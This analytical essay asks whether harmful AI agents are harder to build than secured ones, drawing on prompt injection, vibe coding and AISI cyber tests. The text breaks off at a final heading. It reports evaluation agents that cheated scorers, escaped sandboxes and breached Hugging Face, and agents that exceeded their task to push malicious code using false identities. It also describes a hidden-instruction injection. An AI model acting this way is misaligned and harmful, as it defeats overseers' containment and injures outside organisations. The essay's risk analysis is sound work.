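# Are dangerous AI agents harder to build than secure ones? The argument and the case of inexperienced developers

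## What is being compared

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly gets an instruction from a language model and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, only produces text in response to text. An agent acts on that text, so an error that would be a wrong sentence in a chatbot can delete a folder or send a payment to the wrong person.

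As agents have spread, some people have argued that, with today's AI, building an agent capable of serious harm takes more skill, money and access than building a well-secured one. If that is right, it is fairly reassuring, because few people could build a harmful agent and most others could protect theirs. The usual reply is that inexperienced developers now deploy agents quickly, with wide permissions and little protection. The claim has no founding text or recognised author, so "dangerous", "secure" and "harder" have no fixed meanings, which causes much of the disagreement.

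### How an agent works

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats agency as a matter of degree. It considers a system more agentic when its goals and surroundings are more complex, when it plans and adapts more independently, and when it acts more directly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses a shorter definition, in which an agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

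The loop runs in ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness. The harness holds the tools, keeps a record of what has happened so far and decides which actions to allow. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer, Gabriel Chua, who describes the company's coding agent in much the same way, as a model with instructions and tools inside a runtime that executes tasks. Suppose that somebody asks an agent to find the plumber's last e-mail and put the appointment in the calendar. The first turn of the loop goes like this:

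1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the goal (the user's request) and the current state (the available tools and everything that has happened so far, which at the start is nothing).
2. The model replies with text that names an action, here a search of the mailbox for "plumber".
3. The harness checks the reply against whatever rules it has and runs the search.
4. The harness adds the result, the text of the plumber's message, to the state and goes back to step 1.

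On the second turn the model proposes a calendar entry, on the third a short answer to the user, and the loop ends.

The check in step 3 is optional. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a bare version of the program that "blindly executes" whatever the model suggests. He adds that standard coding agents come with long lists of commands they will not run, but somebody has to write such a list, and a person who assembles an agent at home may not know it is missing.

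An agent's permissions determine which files, accounts, networks and commands the harness can use on its behalf. How competently the agent uses them depends mostly on the model. Permissions and competence vary independently, so a mediocre model that can delete everything in a company's database because it has the password can do more damage than an excellent model that can only read one calendar.

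### Prompt injection and vibe coding

Step 4 of the loop is vulnerable because the plumber's message goes into the same text as the user's request, and the sender can write anything in it. If the message contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to send the ten latest invoices to an outside address, the model receives that instruction too and may propose sending them on the next turn. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if they came from its user. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant's CV with an invisible instruction for the screening system to approve the candidate for interview.

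Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Willison explains that both attacks come from combining trusted and untrusted text. He also distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is normally the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to break its rules. Willison helped to spread the term, but he credits it to a Twitter user who wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022, four months before Willison used it.

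SQL injection has a remedy that does not work for language models. Programmers can stop it by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but a language model has no separate channels. A harness may wrap fetched text in a note that it is for information only, but *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, explains that this is unreliable because the model cannot always tell safe text from unsafe. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likewise says that detection, special training and markers around data all try to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider can talk into misusing its real powers. Defences help, but none of them creates the missing separation, and complete mitigation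 may never come, according to the agency's view as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

Vibe coding is relevant to the dispute because it lets people without training make software. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase in a post on X in February 2025. O'Toole (2025), in *Word*, records the post's time stamp as 2 February, while Willison gives the date as 6 February. Karpathy described telling an AI tool what he wanted, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in until the program worked. The aim was to "forget that the code even exists". He thought this acceptable for throwaway weekend projects.

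The term has since broadened towards any use of AI in programming, but several writers defend a narrower meaning. Willison (2025) argues in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that AI-written code is ordinary software development if a developer has reviewed and tested it and can explain it to somebody else. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Vibe coding* also excludes work that a human has reviewed. In *Vibe Coding*, Fowler (2026) uses a separate name, agentic programming, for what experienced people do when they let a model write all their code but still care about its structure. The distinction matters here because a statistic about "AI-generated code" covers both people who check the code and people who don't.

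A vibe coder can also encounter agents in two ways. The tool that writes the code is itself an agent, running on the vibe coder's machine with whatever permissions it has. The software it produces may be another agent or an ordinary web application with no agent in it. An insecure web shop built this way is a real problem, but it is relevant to the argument about dangerous agents only as something an attacker's agent could break into.

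### Dangerous, secured and careless agents

"Dangerous" and "safe" sound like two ends of one scale. The dispute involves at least three things that do not lie on it.

A dangerous agent is one able to cause serious harm to people or organisations outside its deployer, whether or not anyone intends it. Serious harm means damage at least on the scale of a major breach of an organisation. Catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or the failure of systems that a society depends on, is a higher threshold, and an agent can be dangerous without coming near it. An owner's bad intentions don't make an agent dangerous if it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the agentic commons* recalls that somebody built an autonomous agent named ChaosGPT soon after GPT models became widely available. This is evidence that some people will build agents with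 harmful intentions, but it doesn't establish whether ChaosGPT could have caused any harm.

A secured agent is one whose permissions, isolation and checks limit the damage from errors and hijacking to a small, known loss. A secured version of the mail agent, for example, might read messages and draft replies but need the owner's click before sending anything. An agent can meet this definition even if its model sometimes errs or falls for an injection. In a July 2026 working draft on AI security policy, the security specialist who signs as ekr (2026) writes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. If "secured" meant immune, no amount of work would currently be enough to secure an agent, and the claim that dangerous agents are harder to build would fail at once. The claim is worth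 discussing only under the weaker, achievable standard.

A careless agent has wide permissions and lacks those protections. The mail agent becomes careless when its owner lets it read, send and delete mail without asking, on the computer that also holds the tax records. Such agents often fail in ways that are more odd than sinister. *Agents of Chaos*, which reports eleven case studies, describes agents that obeyed people other than their owners, and one that disabled its own e-mail client because it had no tool for deleting a message. "Careless" describes how the agent is deployed, not how experienced its owner is. Willison (2025) quotes a developer who called running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" but did it anyway. The developer enjoyed giving his coding agents ever more freedom and let one into his production systems on Google Cloud, where it wiped a database password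 and locked his network.

Other agents do no harm because they are weak. Their models lose track after a few steps or cannot use their tools correctly. People easily mistake this for safety, since a weak agent and a secured one have the same clean record. But the owner can make a weak agent strong by switching to a newer model, often by changing a single setting, and the agent's permissions stay as wide as they were. Pointers Gone Wild's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) makes the related point that the chance of any one agent going wrong may fall over time while the possible damage grows, because agents become more capable and their owners connect them to more services as trust builds up. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a bad failure halved and the damage from one grew tenfold, the expected damage would be five times what it was.

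### What "harder" means

Building an agent takes at least four things: skill, money, time and access. Skill is what the builder has to know. Money pays for model use, computers and staff. Time includes testing and upkeep. Access covers things the builder cannot simply learn or buy, such as a login to the system the agent will act on, or a model without the provider's safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring against harmful use).

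One agent can be harder to build than another on some of these four parts and easier on others. A criminal who already has an administrator's stolen password might use an agent to attack a company in an evening, whereas a careful team might spend weeks securing an assistant that answers customers' questions. The harmful agent would take less time, but the access it needs would be much harder to get for anyone without the password. A claim that one agent is harder to build than another is clear only if it holds on all four parts, or if the speaker says how to weigh them against each other. Difficulty also depends on who is building the agent. An employee who can already log in to a hospital's records has access that an outsider might never get.

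A beginner can see whether an application works, but has no comparable way of seeing whether it is safe. Every's *I Vibe Coded a Security Risk* describes how a self-described "baby vibe coder" had a feature running in public before anyone checked its security, when an agent reviewing the code warned that it had to come down. *The VibeSec reckoning*, from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a marketing colleague without a technical background who built a working prototype for assembling videos, which a specialist team then had to make fit for use across the company. During that work, the AI tool recommended opening the file storage to the public and justified this by saying that every company does it. On another occasion, a service account was able to create access tokens far beyond its task. People caught both errors because they knew what to ask. Thoughtworks sells this kind of expertise,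 so its general warnings call for some caution, but the episode is first-hand and fits the beginner's account, since building the prototype took no engineering background but protecting it did.

### The claim and the reply in symbols

Let D be the cost of building a dangerous agent and S the cost of building a secured one. The claim is then

D > S.

The comparison has to specify a job for the secured agent. This is most naturally an ordinary job, such as handling mail, writing code or answering customers, done with models that anyone can use today. Read this way, the claim seems somewhat plausible at first. Newport comes close to it when he contrasts everyday coding agents with the agents behind the autonomous hacking attacks of summer 2026, which he says needed four additional properties, including hacking tools. However, he does not compare costs, and his criticism is of the companies that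 build such agents.

Now let C be the cost of a careless agent that does the same ordinary job. Whoever secures an agent has to do what the careless builder does and then add narrower permissions, isolation and checks. Write P for the cost of those protections, and

S = C + P.

So C is lower than S whenever P is greater than zero. The gap can shrink if a platform supplies the protections ready-made. Willison gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Artifacts, which is for small applications rather than agents. It runs a beginner's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The code cannot make requests to other sites, so it also cannot fetch outside data. This makes it less useful to the user, and that loss is part of P.

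Once C is included, the reply about inexperienced developers can accept the whole ordering C < S < D. As a hypothetical example, a careless agent might take two hours to build, a secured one forty, and a dangerous one a thousand. D is then much larger than S, but a builder who stops after two hours, because the agent works and there is no prompt to spend another thirty-eight hours securing it, still has a careless agent. A low S helps only if developers do the work of securing their agents.

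There are signs that C has become very low. Newport (2026), in *AI Reality Check*, describes how OpenClaw, an open-source framework released on 25 January 2026, lets average people build their own agents without the safeguards that commercial companies put into theirs. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reports that a developer told his OpenClaw agent to build Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, and that the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents less than a week later. One person can register many agents, so this figure does not show how many people built agents or how many of the agents were careless. On the missing protections, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, concedes that users share the blame when they do not keep separate backups, as any experienced programmer would. But he complains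 that the industry has just produced a generation of vibe coders who do not know to do this.

The definitions also allow a stronger reply, which gets confused with the weaker one. D is the cost of the cheapest agent that can do serious harm, whether or not the harm is intended. If a single careless agent that costs less than S can do serious harm, then D is also less than S. A critic therefore has to either concede or deny that D > S. A critic who concedes it can argue that careless agents do their damage in large numbers, each below the threshold, or by giving human attackers a way in. That argument needs evidence about how many careless agents there are and what they typically destroy. A critic who denies it needs only one well-documented careless agent that could do serious harm unaided, provided that its builder did not start with access that almost nobody has.

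Comparing S and D as single amounts also ignores how often each effort is needed. Every deployer has to put in S, and has to keep doing so as the agent gains tools. Someone who wants to do harm puts in D once, and if the result is software, copying it takes almost no effort.

### The older premise: safe systems are harder

Writers on AI risk long assumed something that sounds like the reverse of D > S. The World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016) presents it as widely accepted that making a machine that can perceive, learn and carry out varied tasks is hard, and that making one that is also safe is much harder.

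In March 2020 Asya Bergal built a scenario on that premise. It concerns AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, asks what happens if a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She gives four conditions that would make this likely:

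- Safe AGI is considerably more difficult to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends on software more than on computing power.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.
- Organisations cannot keep their software secret for long, whether because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

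She bases her argument on machine learning as she saw it then. Large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources, and the field's openness spread knowledge fast. She also mentions a variant in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect people against the unsafe systems that follow. She offers this tentatively and asks readers whether the scenario deserves attention at all.

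In the discussion under Bergal's post, one reader objected that a few actors would be able to build AGI before many could, that one of them probably would, and that things would then get much better or much worse before many others were able to build it. Another replied that if each actor able to build an unsafe AGI has a one per cent chance of doing so, the first such system should appear when about a hundred actors are able to build one. (With a hundred independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.) The first reader thought one per cent was too optimistic. Whatever the right figure, difficulty matters in this debate because the easier an unsafe AGI is to build, the more actors can build it, and a small chance per actor adds up.

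Bergal's first condition and the claim D > S can both be true, because they compare different systems. Bergal compares a safe and an unsafe system of the same ability. That is the relation between S and C, and it holds almost by construction, because making a system safe takes extra work. D > S compares an agent with unusual powers to a secured agent with ordinary ones. One can consistently believe that unsafe AGI would be easier to build than safe AGI, and that a secured mail assistant is easier to build today than an agent that can break into a bank.

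Bergal leaves open why anyone would build the unsafe system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes up that question in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, which is a far higher bar than serious harm. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a computer, and that such a computer would soon surpass people because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read very quickly. Once the principles are known, he argues, somebody could build such a system without aligning its goals with human welfare.

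People might build a dangerous AI on purpose or unwittingly. If the recipe is public and the means are accessible, one or a few people who want mass death are enough. A company or an army may also give a system more autonomy to beat its rivals, and the system may then pursue a harmful subgoal on the way to a goal that its makers thought harmless. Bengio counts competitive pressure among the causes, since it favours more autonomous systems whether or not anyone has checked them. In his view, even knowing how to build a safe superintelligence would not remove the danger, because other people could still build an unsafe one.

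Bergal and Bengio both wrote about systems that did not exist. Bengio says so explicitly, and adds that the language models of 2023 had little or no agency, though programs such as Auto-GPT, an early agent, had shown how to turn them into goal-driven systems. D > S, by contrast, is a claim about current agents, so evidence about them can confirm or refute it, but only for now. A dangerous agent today may need scarce ingredients that a secured mail assistant does not. As ordinary models gain the abilities that serious harm requires, those ingredients stop being scarce, and D falls towards C, the difficulty of setting up an agent without protections, which anybody can do. If D drops below S, Bergal's ordering will apply to ordinary agents too, even without AGI.

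## What an agent needs before it can do serious harm

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations, although nobody had told them to. In an essay published that September, Newport lists four properties that separate the agents behind those attacks from the coding agents that millions of developers use every day:

- They have tools and reference material for breaking into computers.
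- Their model no longer has the guardrails that would make it decline dangerous or illegal requests.
- Their harness checks few or none of the actions that the model proposes.
- They run for long periods, sometimes days, without a person watching, and the harness keeps asking the model for another idea whenever one fails.

Newport calls this a "very narrow type" of system. For contrast, he cites OpenAI, which scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. OpenAI was checking its own product, but the sample is large enough to suggest that such incidents are at least rare in ordinary use.

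Newport does not claim that D > S. Readers have to infer it from how narrow the class is, and the inference is weaker than it looks because two of the four properties are omissions. A harness has no checks if the builder doesn't write any, and an agent is unsupervised if nobody watches it. Both omissions are already part of C, what it takes to build a careless agent. D can exceed C only because of the tools, the missing guardrails, and three things that Newport mostly takes for granted: a model good enough to use the tools, money for computing, and a target that the agent can reach.

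Written out, the cost of a dangerous agent is

D = C + m + g + t + k + r,

where m is the extra cost of a sufficiently capable model, g the cost of getting it without safeguards, t the cost of suitable tools, k the cost of the additional computing, and r the cost of reaching a target. Since S = C + P, D is greater than S exactly when

m + g + t + k + r > P.

The terms are in different units, and for some builders a single term may be so large that the others stop mattering. But the inequality is still a reason to track the five extras, because if all of them become easy to obtain, a dangerous agent will be only a little harder to build than a careless one.

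### A capable model

ChaosGPT, the amateur experiment of April 2023, had some of what Newport lists but achieved nothing. Its anonymous owner took the early agent Auto-GPT, put the destruction of humanity among its goals and let it run without asking for approval. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter. Above all, it lacked a model that could carry out a long plan. The models of the time were very weak at the kind of work that serious harm requires. Even a year later, the best ones could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. ChaosGPT's failure in 2023 is therefore little evidence of what the same owner could do with a model from 2026.

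AISI's main test of long attacks is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved a second network, which the April version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

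Luck could account for part of the improvement between the two versions, because each made only ten attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. The more important result is that any model finishes at all.

A simple calculation helps explain why weaker models fail so completely at such attacks. Suppose each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, so the chance of completing all 32 is p³². A model needs a p of about 0.963 to finish 3 times in 10, and about 0.984 to finish 6 times in 10. With a p of 0.85, it would look quite competent on any single step but finish only about once in 180 attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and models tend to stall at particular ones. But they show how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that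 almost never completes an attack into one that often does, which means a high m can fall suddenly.

The trend in shorter tasks supports the same conclusion. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it found that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend, but AISI cannot say by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completes all six every time.

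These results support a high D in one respect. Until April 2026 no model that AISI had tested could complete the 32-step attack, so even a skilled developer building a harness around one of them was unlikely to produce an agent that could. The tests also leave out much of the difficulty of a real attack. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered. In the inequality, this means the test measures m but not r.

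### Harm that takes laboratory work

An agent is well suited to breaking into computers because it can do everything required through text and commands. Some other routes to catastrophic harm require physical steps, such as the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. An agent that can't act physically can only advise the person doing that work.

The one randomised trial of how much that advice helps beginners had 153 participants and used models from mid-2025. About four people with access to models completed the work (5.2 per cent), compared with about five without access (6.6 per cent).

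The trial suggests that a model did not make up for missing laboratory skill, which would keep D very high for this kind of harm, but the small numbers weaken that conclusion. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better, so the data are compatible with models nearly doubling the success rate. The trial also tested people who asked models for help, not agents acting alone, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the models of 2026. It is reasonable evidence that laboratory skill was still scarce in mid-2025, but it doesn't show how scarce that skill is now.

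### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence against a high D comes from OpenAI, which accidentally produced dangerous agents while trying to measure how dangerous its models were. In July 2026 it was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to see what they could do.

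OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the collection included 198 exercises that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that a shared service for installing software let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. The 198 exercises make up 22 per cent of the collection but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed in these messages.

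The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took no payment from OpenAI for this work, but it accepted free computing credit and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the software that scored their exercises worked, so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the attack could not have improved their results.

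Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI adds that they obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and that agents later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The known losses were modest for such an extensive breach. Still, ability makes an agent dangerous, and a group of agents with this much access to a company's servers could have done far more damage if its goal had required it. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, describes the attack as the first known case of a collective of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

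OpenAI ran a test without intending to build a dangerous agent, and the danger came from a capable model pursuing an exercise it could not solve. If D means deliberate effort to make an agent harmful, D was about zero in this case. This seriously weakens the argument that dangerous agents are rare because they take a lot of work to build.

OpenAI had every scarce ingredient at once. The attack was driven by an internal research model that the public could not use, and OpenAI decided for itself how many safeguards to leave on. The agents that did most of the damage used what the company describes as an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", which takes a great deal of computing. To give some idea of the scale, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credit just to analyse what the agents had written and run a few experiments. The Hugging Face agents therefore do not refute D >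 S, because their builder started with access that almost nobody has.

OpenAI's agents also fit Newport's list less neatly than he suggests. Their guardrails were reduced and they ran for days, as he says, but OpenAI had also put each one in a sandbox with internet access switched off. The agents found gaps in the sandboxes. This was closer to a failed attempt to secure a strong model than to an inexperienced developer carelessly leaving agents running on a laptop. The agents' persistence also seems to have come at least partly from the model. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model had increasingly rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and that its agents rarely gave up even when an exercise looked impossible. A developer who uses such a model may therefore get a persistent agent without programming it to be persistent.

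The number of agents also mattered. METR judges that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ruined their own chances at an exercise to gather information for the others. METR admits that it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation helped and how much was distraction, and OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way. But if many agents are necessary, the relevant D is the cost of running hundreds of them at once, which puts k out of reach for most hobbyists.

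Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the test, reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. This is some evidence that the attack did not require a secret model. But these agents played a secondary part, and it is unclear from METR's account whether they would have made any progress without the internal model's discoveries. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

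### Agents on the open internet

Later in July, AISI had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes one hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed, and it had switched off the filters that model developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour in this field.

AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations outside the exercise, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent). AISI warns that most of the 19 actions belong to one connected line of activity, so these rates are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way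 elsewhere.

In the most serious attempt, the agents tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, and the agents did not try to break out of their sandbox. AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

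Part of the explanation is again that the exercise looked impossible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. But in other runs, the agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

Getting suitable tools adds almost nothing to D once a model is good enough and has an internet connection, because the agent can fetch what it lacks. In the inequality, t is then close to zero, and the first item on Newport's list is no longer much of an obstacle. Reaching a target is harder. The agents had a capable model, no filters, a live connection and plenty of time, but they failed because the people they approached were careful. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. An agent that can try many targets needs only one careless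 person, so r can be high for each target but fairly low overall.

### Criminals with few technical skills

OpenAI and AISI have expert staff and permission to remove safeguards. Criminals usually have neither, so their record is a better guide to what an outsider needs. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that criminals with few technical skills were using its models for work that would previously have taken years of training, such as developing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The cases behind this statement are more mixed evidence for a low D than the statement itself suggests.

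In the leading case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which the company calls "vibe hacking", a criminal used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal personal data and extort the owners. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, the operation hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. This is serious harm, and the criminal did it with a commercial agent whose safeguards were in place. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the agent had carried out the operation from end to end.

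However, Anthropic describes this criminal as sophisticated, and Klein says the change is that one skilled person with agents can now do what once took a team of skilled people. That saves labour, but it doesn't show that an unskilled person could have done the same, so it reduces the time and staff in D more than it reduces the knowledge.

The cases that do involve low skill are different. In one case in the report, someone had AI write ransomware and then sold it to others. The buyers of such ransomware get dangerous software, but it need not contain an agent. A person who cannot program may therefore be able to make or buy a harmful *program* with a model's help well before they can run a harmful *agent*. Reports that AI has "lowered the barrier to cybercrime" tend to combine the two, but only the ability to run a harmful agent is evidence about D.

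More recent evidence suggests that the distinction is fading. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that low-risk and high-risk actors no longer differ in technical skill but in "orchestration", the ability to organise models and tools into a sustained operation. A person also has to learn orchestration, though probably faster than programming and network security, which take years. Better agents may well take over part of it, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack divided work among themselves without a human organiser.

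The sample includes only people who used Anthropic's models and were caught by Anthropic, so it misses anyone careful enough to escape notice and anyone who runs a model on a private computer. Some banned accounts may not have harmed anyone. The finding is better evidence of how known offenders differ from one another than of how many people could become dangerous if they tried.

### Open-weight models and the price of an attempt

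A developer can easily get a version of its own strong model without safeguards, and the extortion case shows that criminals do not always need one. Others who want one usually turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot monitor how people use such a model or ban them from using it, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

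AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On long simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards barely slowed its testers, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

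How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the leading models improve. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then a model that trails by L months can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7). That factor is about 1.8 for a lag of 4 months and 2.8 for 7 months, so the open model could handle tasks between roughly a third and somewhat more than half as long as the best closed model can. This would be a substantial handicap against a difficult target but would hardly matter against an easy one.

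AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Tests of Kimi K3 soon gave a partial answer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The table compares this with the earlier results.

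| Model | Weights | Full completions | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | none | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | closed | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | closed | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | open | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | open weights planned | 1 of 10 | 17 |

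Kimi K3's average is level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Its first full completion came little more than three months after Mythos Preview's, but one success in ten could be a fluke, so the average is the safer measure. The best American models now reach step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 is also much weaker at turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack, which is a central part of the work. On 41 such tasks it never achieved the most severe result, full control over what the program runs, while the strongest models did so on about 20. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it is given initial access and told to do so. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such attacks.

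These attacks are cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on the 32-step network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, the expected cost of one success is c/q. AISI gives no price for Kimi K3, but if an attempt cost $85 and one in ten succeeded, the expected cost of a success would be $850. Even if only one in a hundred succeeded, it would be $8,500, which a small business or a determined individual could afford. These figures are for a network with no defenders. A target that detects and blocks attempts would raise the cost through r and q, and a campaign on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would need a far larger k.

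OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face attack. If the lag AISI measured also applied to OpenAI's internal model, this would happen between November 2026 and February 2027. That extrapolation is shaky because AISI measured the lag against released models on its own tests. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting the danger as a problem for the whole industry. Still, Kimi K3 gives no reason to expect a much longer wait.

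### Effort or access

Of the five extra requirements, getting tools is now almost no obstacle, and avoiding safeguards is no obstacle for anyone content with an open-weight model. Computing is cheap for one attempt on a weak network and expensive for a campaign by hundreds of agents. How hard it is to get a capable enough model depends on the target. Models that can attack a small, badly defended network are easy to get and becoming easier, but those needed against a well-defended one may exist only inside a few companies and among their approved testers. A way into the target is generally still scarce, though an employee with a login already has one. Laboratory skill is needed only for certain kinds of catastrophic harm, and the evidence on it is a year old.

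So D measures access more than effort. ChaosGPT's owner wanted a destructive agent but didn't have a model capable enough to be one. OpenAI did not want a destructive agent, but it had the model, the computing power and the authority to reduce safeguards, and its agents broke into another company. Intention and hard work seem to explain very little of this difference.

D > S is probably still true for an outsider who wants to attack a well-defended organisation, because no reasonable amount of work would get that person either a leading model without safeguards or a way into the organisation. It looks false for the companies that build the leading models, because in their tests the dangerous agent appeared with no extra effort and containment failed. It may also be false for an outsider who would settle for attacking a small company with poor security. Taking over such a company's network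 would arguably count as serious harm, and a model with the technical ability to do it sometimes is no longer confined to a laboratory. For that person, apart from r, D may already be less than the effort of securing an ordinary agent well.

A task that takes effort gets easier gradually, as people learn and tools improve, but access to a model can change in a day, when a company publishes the weights. AISI points out that such a release is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. It doesn't directly lower r, which depends on how well the people who run the target have protected it and any agents they have connected to it.

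## What it takes to secure an agent

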